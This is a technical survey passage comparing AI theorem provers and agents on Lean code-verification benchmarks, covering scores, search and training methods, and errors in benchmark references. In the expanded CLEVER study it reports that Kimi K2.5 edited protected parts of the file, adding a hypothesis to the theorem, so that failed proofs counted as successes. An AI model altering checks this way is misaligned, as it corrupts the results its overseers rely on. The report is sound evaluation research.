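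Goedel-Code-Prover's proved score is 68.8% and Aristotle's is 84.7%, a gap of 16 points. Their resolved scores, which also count refutations, are 81.0% and 96.8%. Comparing one system's proved score with another's resolved score can badly distort the gap. For example, comparing Goedel-Code-Prover's 68.8% with Aristotle's 96.8% gives a gap of 28 points.

| System | Date | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
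| o4-mini | 2025 | one attempt | 3.6% proved |
| o3 | 2025 | one attempt | 4.9% proved |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 2025 | one attempt | 11.2% proved |
| Best of six models | 2025 | up to 64 rounds of repair | 20.1% proved |
| Aristotle | December 2025 | not stated | 84.7% proved, 96.8% resolved |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | up to 16 rounds of repair | roughly 11% proved |
| Best frontier model in Li and colleagues' test | March 2026 | 128 independent attempts | below 20% proved |
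| Goedel-Code-Prover | March 2026 | search over lemmas | 68.8% proved, 81.0% resolved |
| Aleph | May 2026 | not stated | 100%, with no split |
| EasyProver | October 2026 | many agents with Lean tools | 100% resolved |

The general models' scores stayed at about 20% or lower until the harness improved, as it did with EasyProver.

Aleph is a prover service from the company Logical Intelligence. In May 2026, *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art Across the Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) announced a score of 100% on VERINA and listed it directly above Aristotle's 96.8%, without separating proofs from refutations. If Aleph ran on the same version of the benchmark, at least 23 of its 189 successes must be refutations. If Logical Intelligence used a corrected version, the two scores have different denominators. In either case, the 100% does not mean that Aleph proved all 189 of the original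 statements.

### Results from the companies themselves

Both companies sell the systems they tested, and neither gives the number of attempts, the running time or the cost per task. Their results therefore can't show whether Aristotle is better than a cheaper model with more attempts. It is also unclear how much of either score comes from specialised training. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Tops Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026), the company used general models, including ChatGPT, for "various research and training tasks" while building Aleph.

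The proofs are less of a worry because anyone with the files can check them in Lean. Harmonic also says it used the public version of Aristotle, so an outsider could repeat the test. Logical Intelligence reports that the VERINA team independently confirmed its result. An outright false score is therefore unlikely, but the budget and the split between proofs and refutations are still unknown.

### What a near-perfect score measures

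A score near 100% is good evidence that the best systems can now prove or refute most statements about a standalone function of ten or twenty lines, given its code and a specification. Proof was by far the weakest part of the pipeline on VERINA in 2025, but it may no longer be for programs of this size. The benchmark is also no longer useful for ranking the strongest systems, since Aristotle is only six tasks short of a perfect score.

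The results are less informative about software in use. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks do not represent large verification projects such as the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler. Proofs in such projects depend on definitions and lemmas spread over many files, whereas a VERINA task fits on a page. In Logical Intelligence's own comparison, Aristotle scored 69% on VeriSoftBench, whose tasks come from existing Lean projects. VERINA's proof track also does not test writing the specification, which o3 failed to do about half the time.

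Models may also have seen the tasks in training. Ye and colleagues found no matches for their Lean solutions in a large collection of public code. But that collection dates from 2022 and VERINA has been public since 2025, so newer models could still have trained on the tasks or on published proofs of them. The large gap between code and proof scores in 2025 suggests that memorising a program is not enough to prove it correct. Having seen the proof would help, though, and neither company reports checking for this.

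## Goedel-Code-Prover: an 8-billion-parameter model trained on code proofs

Goedel-Code-Prover, built by researchers at ETH Zürich, Princeton and MiroMind, is the strongest case for a small specialised model. In March 2026 the 8-billion-parameter model proved 68.8% of VERINA's tasks in a test where no frontier model reached 20%. Its Hugging Face download page, *Goedel-Code-Prover-8B*, lists it under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may run or modify it.

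The system combines a search procedure that breaks a large proof into lemmas with a model trained to work inside that procedure. Because other models can run in the same procedure, researchers can estimate how much of the result comes from the search and how much from the training.

### Splitting a goal into lemmas

The search begins with the theorem to be proved, which Li and colleagues call the goal. The model proposes lemmas, leaving their proofs blank, and writes a proof of the goal that uses them. This step is followed by two checks.

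- Lean checks that the lemmas imply the goal, by compiling the model's proof with the lemmas taken as given. The proof has to use every lemma, so the model cannot pad the list.
- A testing tool called quickcheck looks for a counterexample to each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs. If it finds one, the search discards the whole split.

The testing is necessary because a false lemma can imply anything. Li and colleagues give the example of a lemma stating that some list is empty and has a positive length. The model could use that lemma to prove any goal in one line, but the lemma itself can't be proved, so the search would waste its remaining time trying.

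Depending on the benchmark, Lean rejected 45% to 59% of the proposed splits because the lemmas did not imply the goal, and quickcheck refuted at least one lemma in 32% to 46% of runs.

After a successful split, the search tries to split the largest remaining lemma too. It stops after 128 rounds, or earlier if more than 32 lemmas are open. In the published proof of FindSingleNumber, the six lemmas form two levels. The upper level has two lemmas, one stating that the function's result occurs once and the other that all other elements occur twice. The remaining four lemmas support those two.

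### Scoring a split

Several splits of the same goal may pass both checks, so the search needs a way to rank them. Li and colleagues prefer splits that leave simpler lemmas, and they measure simplicity by counting operators. The footprint d of a statement is the number of logical operators (such as ∀, → and ∧) and program operators (such as a call to a list function) that it contains. For a goal G and lemmas L₁ to Lₖ, the score is

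S = r × v

v = 1 if Lean accepts the proof of G from the lemmas and quickcheck refutes none of them, and 0 otherwise

r = max(1 − D / d(G), 0)

D = T × log( exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T) )

D is a smoothed version of the largest lemma's footprint, and T controls the amount of smoothing. The ratio r is the proportion by which the split reduced the footprint.

In Li and colleagues' example, the goal for FindSingleNumber has a footprint of 18. A split produces one lemma with footprint 7, about the element that occurs once, and one with footprint 8, about the others. With T = 1,

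D = log(e⁷ + e⁸) ≈ log(1,097 + 2,981) ≈ 8.31

r ≈ 1 − 8.31/18 ≈ 0.54

If both checks succeed, v is 1 and the score is 0.54. If quickcheck refutes either lemma, the score is 0 no matter how short the lemmas are.

The plain maximum would be simpler, but it doesn't reflect some improvements. For example, if one split leaves two lemmas of footprint 8 and a better split leaves one of 8 and one of 4, the maximum is 8 for both. The smoothed maximum falls from 8.69 to 8.02, so the better split scores higher.

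Counting operators is a crude measure of difficulty, since a short statement can be very hard to prove. Li and colleagues tested the ratio r on 32 theorems with human-written lemmas from two Lean libraries. Of the 14 theorems about program correctness, 9 got a positive ratio, including 0.50 for a proof that merge sort returns a sorted list. The other 18, ten of them from pure mathematics, all got zero. The measure therefore suits program postconditions, which expand into many operators when Lean unfolds the definitions, but even there it was zero for five splits that experts had chosen.

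On VERINA, the score predicted which theorems the system would prove, with an AUROC of 0.903, meaning that a randomly chosen proved theorem had a better score than a randomly chosen unproved one about 90% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as support for ranking splits by the score. They note in an appendix that they calculated the AUROC with an unnormalised score, which is not divided by the size of the goal. Short theorems tend to leave short lemmas, so part of the 0.903 may reflect only that short theorems are easier. The AUROC is weaker evidence that the higher-scoring of two splits of the same theorem is better.

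### Proving the lemmas

When the splitting ends, the same model tries to prove each remaining lemma. It receives the Lean file and the open goal and replies with an edit to the proof. Lean then compiles the result. If there are errors, the model receives them and tries again, up to 128 times per lemma. The prompt recommends tactics in order, beginning with `grind`, an automatic tactic, and ending with proof by induction. The full proof is complete when every lemma is proved.

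Each run has a limit of 30 minutes per problem. A user can launch several runs in parallel and keep the first proof that Lean accepts. Longer runs and more runs both raised the success rate, which was still rising at the largest budgets Li and colleagues tried.

### Training on frontier models' proofs

Li and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open general model. They collected about 5,000 programming problems from LeetCode and a public set of coding exercises, and used GPT-5.2 to turn each one into a Lean program with a specification. They revised the results until Lean could read them and quickcheck found no counterexample.

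Li and colleagues then used frontier models to generate training examples, with GPT-5.2 producing splits and Gemini 3 Flash producing proofs of lemmas. They kept only splits with a positive score and only proofs that the kernel accepted. This left 281,000 examples of splitting and 151,000 of proving, about a hundred in total for each original problem, and they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the mixture.

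The next stage was reinforcement learning. A split earns a score between 0 and 1, while a proof either passes or fails. According to Li and colleagues, if the two rewards are simply combined, splitting dominates the training and the model stops improving at proofs. They therefore used reinforcement learning only for splitting. For each theorem, the model proposed eight splits, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. For proving, they continued supervised training on accepted proofs, at a low weight of 0.08. The model attempted each lemma first, and a frontier model took over if it failed. They added the lemmas from successful splits to the training problems, which gave the model a steady supply of easier theorems.

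Goedel-Code-Prover therefore depended on frontier models in both stages of its training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not trained a version without them. Their result is good evidence that a small model can learn this skill from larger ones, but it provides little evidence about whether a small model could learn it without them.

LeetCode is also a source of VERINA's tasks, so the model could have trained on test problems. Li and colleagues removed training problems whose title or description exactly matched a test problem. They also compared the Lean programs and found that 3 of the 427 test programs shared a run of 100 or more characters with a training program, and none shared 200. A separate comparison of meaning flagged two VERINA tasks, but their specifications or code differed enough from the training versions that the proofs would not carry over. Direct copying of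 proofs is therefore unlikely. However, GPT-5.2 wrote the Lean programs used for training as well as those that Li and colleagues used for CLEVER and AlgoVeri, which supply only specifications. The model may therefore have benefited from a familiar coding style on those two benchmarks. This concern does not apply to VERINA, which comes with its own programs.

### Results on three benchmarks

In all three tests, the system received the code and the specification and had to write the proof. The proof could use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

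| Benchmark | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Mean lemmas per proof | Mean lines per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 130 (68.8%) | 23 | 17.0 | 167 |
| CLEVER | 161 | 87 (54.0%) | 10 | 12.1 | 138 |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 48 (62.3%) | 14 | 8.5 | 130 |
| All three | 427 | 265 (62.0%) | 47 | 14.4 | 154 |

The 47 refuted statements have no proof, so the system proved 265 of at most 380 provable statements, or about 70%. On CLEVER and AlgoVeri, 24 of the 238 statements were false even though Li and colleagues had checked GPT-5.2's programs by hand. Experts wrote AlgoVeri's specifications with great care, so its 14 false statements probably result from errors in the programs.

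The longest proof was 680 lines. AlgoVeri has the most difficult algorithms of the three sets, but its proofs are the shortest on average. The averages cover only the theorems the system proved, which on AlgoVeri were presumably the easier ones.

Li and colleagues compared the system with five frontier models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and with four provers trained mainly on mathematics. Every baseline had 128 attempts per task. Li and colleagues give these overall scores on their project page:

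- GPT-5.3-Codex, the best of the frontier models: 18.5%
- Goedel-Prover-V2, with 32 billion parameters: 21.5%
- DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion: 21.8%

The best baseline was BFS-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter model that searches for a proof one tactic at a time. It reached 23.8%, compared with 62.0% for Goedel-Code-Prover, which is the basis for the headline claim of a 2.6-fold improvement.

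### Unequal budgets

A run of the search can take far more work than a baseline attempt. Most baselines made 128 attempts, writing a whole proof in a single pass each time without seeing any error messages. One run of the search may use 128 rounds of splitting, followed by 128 rounds of proving for each of up to 32 lemmas. That is a maximum of 128 + 32 × 128 = 4,224 rounds, before counting parallel runs. A round takes less compute with an 8-billion-parameter model than with a larger one, but nobody has measured whether the totals are comparable. Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their comparisons do not measure efficiency at equal cost or the effect of a model's size, but they still stress in the abstract that the system beats provers up to 84 times larger.

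More sampling would not have made the mathematics provers competitive. Li and colleagues gave BFS-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 up to 1,024 attempts, and both levelled off well before that limit. The comparison is weaker in its treatment of the frontier models, which had no access to Lean while writing. This is unusual in 2026, when most people run general models as agents that can compile their work.

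### How much is search and how much is training

Li and colleagues tested other models in their own search on VERINA, sometimes replacing only the model that splits goals or only the one that proves lemmas.

| Splits the goal | Writes the proofs | Proved on VERINA |
|---|---|---|
| no splitting | Gemini 3 Flash | 37 tasks (19.6%) |
| no splitting | GPT-OSS-120B | 38 tasks (20.1%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B | 85 tasks (44.9%) |
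| GPT-5.2-Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 103 tasks (54.4%) |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini 3 Flash | 110 tasks (58.2%) |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 112 tasks (59.2%) |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 130 tasks (68.7%) |

The last row is the headline result, rounded slightly differently. The first row is less certain because Li and colleagues give 19.6% for Gemini 3 Flash in one place and 26.4% in another. The lower figure fits their statement that the best frontier model scored below 20% on VERINA.

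The rise from 19.6% to 68.8% of tasks proved is a gain of 93 tasks. Using frontier models inside the search adds 66 of these, and replacing those models with the trained one adds the other 27. By this count, about 70% of the gain comes from search and 30% from training. If the baseline is 26.4% instead, search accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

That estimate probably slightly overstates the search's contribution, because the second step also brought in GPT-5.2-Pro, a stronger model than Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B allows a cleaner comparison because it was tested both with and without the search. It proved 38 tasks without the search and 85 with it, a gain of 47. Goedel-Code-Prover, with a fifteenth of the parameters, proved 45 more tasks than GPT-OSS-120B did with the search. Compared with a large open model, search and training contributed about equally.

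None of these comparisons includes Qwen3-8B before its training. An untrained model of that size would very likely do worse than GPT-OSS-120B, so training probably accounts for most of what the 8-billion-parameter model can do. The training is worth about 14 points on VERINA to someone who can pay for frontier models and run them in this search, but it is probably worth far more to someone who has to run a small model on their own machines, perhaps because the code is confidential.

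The two trained roles also work better together. Using the trained model only to split goals added 3.8 points to the frontier pair's score, and using it only to write proofs added 4.8, but using it for both added 14.3. Li and colleagues attribute this to the two skills adapting to each other, which is plausible because the model practised on lemmas it had produced itself. The separate gains are only seven and nine tasks on one benchmark, though, so their exact sizes are unreliable.

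### General models with better tools

The table cannot separate the effect of splitting the goal from the effect of error messages, because the runs without splitting also had no feedback from Lean, while the search had up to 128 rounds of it per lemma. Two other studies gave general models feedback without this search, and the results of both suggest that much of the gain is possible without splitting the goal in advance.

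In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) describe their earlier experiment on proofs for VERINA's own programs and specifications. They set aside six tasks as faulty and tested two systems, neither with any extra training, on the remaining 183. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Claude Opus 4.5 with tools that displayed the open goals and searched Lean's library. With three attempts per task, it proved 136 (74%). Numina-Lean-Agent, which adds a tool for drafting informal proofs and a second model to discuss them with, proved 159 (87%).

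If the two studies used the same version of the benchmark and the six faulty tasks are unprovable, Goedel-Code-Prover proved 130 of the same 183 tasks (71%), slightly fewer than an ordinary coding agent with a general model. Opus 4.5 was available before Goedel-Code-Prover came out, but it scored only about 11% in the January 2026 blog post, where it had 16 rounds of repair but not the coding agent's tools. The frontier scores below 20% in Li and colleagues' test therefore reflect single-pass prompting more than what frontier models could do at the time.

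Sosso and colleagues also ran Aristotle on the 183 tasks. It proved 132, fewer than the 160 that Harmonic had announced. Differences in the service version or the number of attempts may explain the gap, but Aristotle's result in this independent test is about level with Goedel-Code-Prover's.

Leo Yao tested GPT-5.4 on VERINA with two harnesses, each with 50 model calls per task. One was the agent loop that had solved 95.0% of the 423 Vericoding tasks. The other was a search over partial proofs, in which a parent agent sent out subagents with different strategies and could adopt a partial proof from one of them as the new starting point. The loop solved 96.3% of VERINA using 45,000 tokens per task, while the search solved 67.7% using 78,000. GPT-5.4 mini also did better with the loop, solving 57.1% compared with 49.2% with the search. These scores are higher than Li and colleagues' partly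 because the model wrote the programs as well as the proofs, so it could avoid the bugs in VERINA's own code.

Yao's search differed from Li and colleagues'. It had no score for ranking splits, its subagents had only five turns each, and the parent adopted a partial proof on just 36% of tasks. Splitting goals may still help, particularly for a model with a short context like Goedel-Code-Prover, whose fine-tuning examples were at most about 10,000 tokens long, but the result shows that a strong general model can do very well without it. Li and colleagues report no plain repair loop for comparison, which is the biggest gap in their case for the search.

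### Why mathematics provers do poorly on code

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 32-billion-parameter prover solves 88% to 90% of miniF2F's competition problems, but it proved 21.5% of the 427 code tasks. Li and colleagues, some of whom worked on both systems, offer three reasons for the drop.

The Goedel-Code-Prover paper calls one obstacle "ungrounded decomposition". Mathematicians write out their proofs in textbooks, papers and online discussions, so a language model sees many examples of how to break a theorem into steps before it sees any Lean. Programmers mostly rely on tests and rarely write down why their code is correct. When they need a formal guarantee, they tend to use automatic solvers, which leave no explanation in words. A model therefore has little to imitate when choosing lemmas about a program, and it often proposes lemmas that are false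 or no simpler than the goal.

"Concept proliferation" means that every program defines functions of its own. Mathematical problems mostly use the same objects, such as real numbers and groups, and Lean's library already has thousands of facts about them. The proof of FindSingleNumber, by contrast, needs a lemma just to connect the program's counting helper to Lean's library. Such work is one reason the VERINA proofs needed 17 lemmas on average for programs of about ten lines.

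The third reason, "tactic distribution shift", is that proofs about code need different tactics. Competition mathematics relies heavily on tactics for algebra and inequalities, such as `linarith`. Proofs about programs deal with lists, machine integers and recursion, for which `grind` and induction work better. A model trained on mathematics often chooses the wrong tactic. Li and colleagues also list `native_decide` among the tactics that code needs, although it relies on Lean's compiler and their scoring rejects proofs that do so.

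The evidence is strongest for the shift in tactics. In Sosso and colleagues' experiment, Kimina-Prover, a mathematics prover with 72 billion parameters, proved 34 of the 183 VERINA tasks in one attempt each. `grind`, a tactic that ships with Lean and uses no language model, proved 33. Mathematical training gave almost no advantage over a single automatic command. In Li and colleagues' own comparison, training the model to prove lemmas also helped slightly more than training it to split goals.

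The case for ungrounded decomposition is weaker. GPT-5.2-Pro had no special training in splitting goals about programs, yet did nearly as well as the trained model when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the proofs (54.4% against 58.2%). Lean and quickcheck could reject its bad proposals, so a lack of written examples may matter much less once a model can test its ideas. Concept proliferation is hard to test with these benchmarks because their programs are all self-contained. In a larger project, the lemmas about a helper function could serve many later proofs.

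A simpler explanation for part of the drop may be that the mathematics provers worked without Lean's error messages. Sosso and colleagues note that Kimina-Prover might do much better with them, and Ye and colleagues had already found that repair helped specialised provers on VERINA. Li and colleagues did not report running a mathematics prover inside their search, where it would have had the same feedback and short lemmas as Goedel-Code-Prover. Without that run, we can't tell how much of the gap between 21.5% and 62.0% comes from training on mathematics rather than code.

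## CLEVER and VeriBench: writing the specification as well as the proof

Goedel-Code-Prover and the mathematics provers all start from a theorem that is already stated in Lean, and they only have to prove it. Writing the statement is a separate skill that requires reading an English description of a program, deciding whatever the description leaves open, and producing a formula that excludes incorrect programs without excluding correct ones.

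Training on the proof checker's verdicts doesn't teach a model to write correct specifications, because Lean accepts any well-formed specification, including a wrong one. Goedel-Code-Prover writes formal statements when it splits a goal into lemmas, but Lean can check that the lemmas imply the goal, and it has no similar way to check a specification against an English description. A prover that only accepts finished statements has no score on specification writing. It could be paired with a general model that writes the specifications, but its contribution would still be measured only on proofs.

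### A hidden reference specification

For CLEVER, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, adapted 161 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a widely used set of small Python exercises. They wrote a Lean reference specification for each problem by hand, which took about 25 minutes on average, plus 15 minutes for a colleague's review. To solve a problem, a model has to complete four steps:

1. Write a specification from the English description, without seeing the reference.
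2. Prove that this specification is equivalent to the reference.
3. Write a program.
4. Prove that the program meets the reference.

With P for the reference, Q for the model's specification and f for any program of the right type, the equivalence theorem is

∀f, (∀x, P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x, Q(f, x))

or in words: a program meets the reference on every input exactly when it meets the model's specification on every input. Problem 53 asks for the sum of two integers. The reference requires that result − x − y = 0, a roundabout form that stops the model from copying the answer out of the specification. A model's specification was result = x + y, and a little algebra proves the theorem in both directions.

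Problem 53 was the only one that any system solved completely in 2025. Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 ten minutes per problem, and they also ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 with COPRA, the proof-search harness that had helped o4-mini little on VERINA. The best system on the two specification steps completed both for 3 of the 161 problems, and the best on the two program steps completed both for 14. These counts are a poor measure of how well the models wrote specifications, because even a good specification fails without an equivalence proof. Between 71% and 87% of the specifications compiled, depending on the system.

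### Claude Code on CLEVER

A year later the scores were far higher. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, later expanded into *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on every stage of CLEVER. The agent had the same kind of Lean tools as in their VERINA experiment and up to an hour per task.

Sosso and colleagues tried three prompts for writing specifications. The first gave only the task. The second added example inputs and guidelines on the style of CLEVER's references. The third, used on the 105 problems still in dispute, asked for every reasonable reading of the description. When a proof was impossible, the agent had to decide whether one of the specifications was wrong or both were valid but different, and justify its verdict. The researchers then reviewed the verdicts by hand.

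| Result | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arguably valid specification in at least one run | 159 of 161 | 98.8% |
| Specification proved equivalent to a sound reference | 65 of 80 | 81.3% |
| Program proved against a sound reference | 70 of 80 | 87.5% |
| Program proved against the agent's own specification | 154 of 157 | 98.1% |

The denominators differ because the study found faults in the benchmark. Only 80 problems had a reference in which nobody found an error. The last row leaves out four problems that are impossible to solve because the fault is in a part of the file that the agent may not change.

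The 98.1% is not comparable with the single problem solved in 2025, because it requires no equivalence proof and counts a success in either of two runs. CLEVER counts a problem as solved only if both the specification half and the program half succeed. Claude Code completed the specification half on 65 of the 80 sound problems and the program half on 70, so it completed both on between 55 and 65. That is still far more than one, though Claude Code also had much more time and several tries at each specification.

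The 98.8% figure depends on judgement, because no checker can certify that a specification is valid. The same model wrote the specifications and judged them first. A few passed as valid until the agent tried to prove a program against them and found the mistake.

The expanded study adds GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model. Each system made 805 proof attempts. Claude failed or ran out of time on 27, GPT-5.4 on 59 and Kimi on 170, even though Kimi had four hours per attempt. Kimi also edited parts of the file that it was supposed to leave alone, such as by adding a hypothesis to the theorem. Some of these edits caused failed attempts to be reported as successes until the researchers added a check. For Claude, the median proof attempt cost $1.17 and the median specification or program $0.25.

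Specialised provers appear only in the researchers' earlier experiment, which also covered VERINA and tested proofs alone. CLEVER has reference programs for 43 problems and 6 extra examples. After the researchers set aside 17 faulty entries, 32 remained:

| System | Proved, of 32 |
|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 32 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | 31 |
| Aristotle | 28 |
| Kimina-Prover (72 billion parameters) | 7 |
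| `grind`, with no language model | 5 |

Four of Kimina-Prover's seven proofs were of the extra examples. It proved three of the 27 HumanEval problems, the same number as `grind`. As on VERINA, the comparison puts Kimina-Prover at a disadvantage, because it had one attempt and no error messages. Goedel-Code-Prover's 54.0% on CLEVER is also a score for proofs alone, so it is not evidence about specification writing. Ganguly and colleagues report that EasyProver resolved 113 of the 143 tasks that still work in a recent version of Lean, but this result has the same limitation.

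### Errors in half of the references

Sosso and colleagues concluded that 81 of CLEVER's 161 problems have a flawed reference. The error is in the specification itself in 80 of them and in a helper function in the other.

One of the 80 is an example that Thakur and colleagues print in their paper to show how a careful specification prevents cheating. Problem 72 asks for a function that returns true exactly when a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. A specification that stated this condition directly would let the model copy it as the program, so the reference breaks it into four clauses:

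- If the result is true, the list is a palindrome.
- If the result is true, the sum is at most w.
- If the list is not a palindrome, the result is false.
- If the sum is more than w, the result is false.

No clause requires the result to be true in any case, so a program that always returns false meets the specification.

Many of the other errors are slips in writing Lean. Fifteen references confuse "and" with "if", usually by joining a precondition to the postcondition with "and". Problem 49, which involves a remainder modulo p, requires p to be positive even when the input p is zero, so no program can satisfy it. Another twelve leave out brackets, so Lean groups the formula differently than intended. In problem 45, this leaves the area of a triangle unconstrained for almost every input. Twenty-one references specify the wrong behaviour. For example, one specifies the smallest prime instead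 of the largest, and another specifies decrypting a message instead of encrypting it.

The finding that about half the references are flawed is well supported. Each verdict comes with an argument, typically a counterexample that a reader can check. GPT-5.4 and Kimi found 77 of the 81 references listed as flawed, and their verdicts were not used to draw up the list. The exact number is less certain, because GPT-5.4 also objected to eight references that Sosso and colleagues accept, mostly where the English can be read in two ways.

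Proof attempts reveal only about half of these errors. Claude identified the reference as wrong in 44 of the 81 flawed problems. In 34 others, it wrote a program to fit the flawed specification, which it could see beforehand, and proved that the program met it. About a third of its 104 proved programs therefore meet a specification that misstates the problem. Other proof scores on CLEVER probably also include such programs. Li and colleagues' counterexample search refuted only ten of the benchmark's statements, and a specification that is too weak produces no counterexample when the program is right.

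### A repair for problem 32

Claude Code also proposed corrections. Problem 32 asks for a root of a polynomial of odd degree, and CLEVER's reference program uses Newton's method, which moves from each guess x to x − p(x)/p′(x). It starts from 1. For p(x) = x³ − 2x + 2, with slope p′(x) = 3x² − 2, the first steps are

p(1) = 1 and p′(1) = 1, so the next guess is 1 − 1/1 = 0

p(0) = 2 and p′(0) = −2, so the next guess is 0 − 2/(−2) = 1

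The program alternates between 0 and 1 until it reaches its step limit, and neither is close to a root.

Claude Code replaced this with bisection. A polynomial of odd degree has opposite signs far to the left and far to the right, so it has a root in between. The program checks the sign at the midpoint, keeps the half where the sign changes, and repeats. Claude's first version had fixed limits on the starting interval and the number of steps, which would be too small for some polynomials with very large coefficients. A second version calculates both from the coefficients.

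In the earlier experiment, Claude Code proposed a fix for each of the 17 faulty entries. Numina-Lean-Agent proved 15 of the corrected statements, while Claude Code and Aristotle proved 9 each. A proof shows only that the corrected program and specification agree, so someone still has to compare the corrected statement with the English description.

### What equivalence to a reference measures

If the reference specification is right, an equivalence proof is about the best possible evidence that a model's specification is right too, because it covers every program and every input, which no set of tests can do. But a model can fail this check with a valid specification and, more rarely, pass it with a useless one.

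Problem 30 asks for the positive numbers in a list. The reference accepts them in any order, while Claude's specification requires their original order. For the input −1, 5, 2, the reference allows both 5, 2 and 2, 5, but Claude's allows only 5, 2. Either reading is defensible, but the two are not equivalent, so Claude's fails. Sosso and colleagues count 13 problems where the reference is sound and no valid specification from the agent matched it. In the first run there were 22 such mismatches. Claude's specification was stricter than the reference in 15 of them, often because the references leave unusual inputs unconstrained, and looser in one.

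Asking the agent for several readings of each description helped little. It wrote 290 candidate specifications for the 105 disputed problems, but proved that a candidate matched the reference specification for only 11 of them. Many of the other problems had a flawed reference, which a candidate could match only by repeating its mistake.

Useless specifications can pass because of the theorem's form. If no program can meet either the reference or the model's specification, both sides of the "↔" are false for every f, so the theorem is true. This happened on problems 67 and 160.

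The 98.8% counted as valid includes at least one specification that no program can meet. Every specification Claude wrote for problem 32 demanded an exact root, but the benchmark requires the program to return a rational number, and x³ + 2 has no rational root. The reference instead accepts any number at which the polynomial is within one millionth of zero, a tolerance that the English description does not mention. Sosso and colleagues classify the exact version as a legitimate reading that differs from the reference.

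Another objection, made in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), is that equivalence proofs are so hard that a low score may reflect weak proving rather than poor specifications. This was probably true of the models that Thakur and colleagues tested. It matters much less for Claude Opus 4.6, which failed to finish the proof on only four problems in the first run. For the strongest agents, the main obstacle is now that their specifications disagree with the reference.

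The same paper proposes a replacement called COINS, which works in Rocq. It substitutes trusted test cases into the specification and requires a proof of each concrete instance, which is far easier than a proof about all programs. This resembles VERINA's use of tests. *Spec-Harness* (2026) applies a similar idea to Java and scores preconditions and postconditions separately so that each fault indicates a repair. Tests would expose the flaw in problem 72, because the reference accepts both true and false for the list [3] with w = 5, when only true is correct.

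Sosso and colleagues suggest removing ambiguity from the descriptions before testing models on them, and having the model prove a program against its own specification. They found that these proof attempts exposed contradictory, vacuous and overly weak specifications that the equivalence check had missed. A successful proof still doesn't guarantee that the specification is right, since Claude proved 34 programs against flawed reference specifications.

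Testing whether a specification is useful would not require a reference specification. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of faults from large Java projects. This is direct evidence that the specifications are useful, but it does not show whether they are complete.

### VeriBench: from Python source to Lean

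*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) relies on a language model's judgement where CLEVER requires an equivalence proof. It gives the agent a Python file containing a short description, the code and some tests. The agent has to write a Lean file with a translation of the program, tests, a precondition, theorems and proofs, and it chooses which theorems to state. The proofs are about the Lean translation, and nothing proves that the translation behaves like the Python original.

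In their conference abstract, Miranda and colleagues describe 896 tasks. The core has 614, and the other 282 imitate code from fields such as aerospace and medical devices. The full paper and the released benchmark have 884 tasks, with 602 in the core. More than half of the tasks concern security, and most of these come in pairs, with a vulnerable function and its safe counterpart.

Stanford's *VeriBench* launch page gives the example of a function that copies one buffer into another. The safe version refuses to copy if the source is longer than the destination, and the vulnerable version doesn't check. The important theorem is that whenever the safe copy succeeds, the source fits. An agent could easily translate the function and prove that a successful copy returns the right bytes without ever stating that theorem.

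The score combines five numbers between 0 and 1:

- c, whether the agent's file compiles
- p, the share of the agent's theorems with a complete proof
- m, how closely the agent's theorems match the reference theorems, in the opinion of a language model
- t, whether the reference program passes its own tests
- q, the share of the reference theorems with a complete proof

score = (c × p × m × t × q)^(1/5)

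This is a geometric mean, so a zero anywhere makes the whole score zero, whereas in an ordinary average a file that compiles could earn credit while proving nothing. Since t and q describe the benchmark, Miranda and colleagues also report an agent score that leaves them out, (c × p × m)^(1/3). For Codex,

agent score = (1.000 × 0.237 × 0.102)^(1/3) ≈ 0.29

and the five-part score is 0.42. The second figure is higher only because the reference files are better than the agent's. An agent with perfect marks on c, p and m would score about 0.88, because the references are incomplete.

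| System | Compiles (c) | Proved (p) | Match (m) | Agent score | Five-part score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 1.000 | 0.237 | 0.102 | 0.289 | 0.417 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.224 | 0.358 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one call | 0.310 | 0.282 | 0.105 | 0.209 | 0.344 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.206 | 0.043 | 0.156 | 0.111 | 0.237 |
| Leanstral v2 | 0.292 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.103 | 0.225 |

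These scores come from the 176 Lean files in the core subset, with an hour per task. On the full set of 884 tasks, Miranda and colleagues measured only whether the files compile. Gemini ran on a somewhat different selection, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

Leanstral, a model specialised for Lean and the only specialised system in the test, came last. Its agent score was half what Sonnet 4.6 scored in a single call with no feedback from Lean. Leanstral did get feedback, but through a fixed loop built for the test, while Codex and Claude Code used their developers' own tools. The result suggests that training for Lean does not by itself teach a model to choose and state theorems, but one model in one harness is weak evidence.

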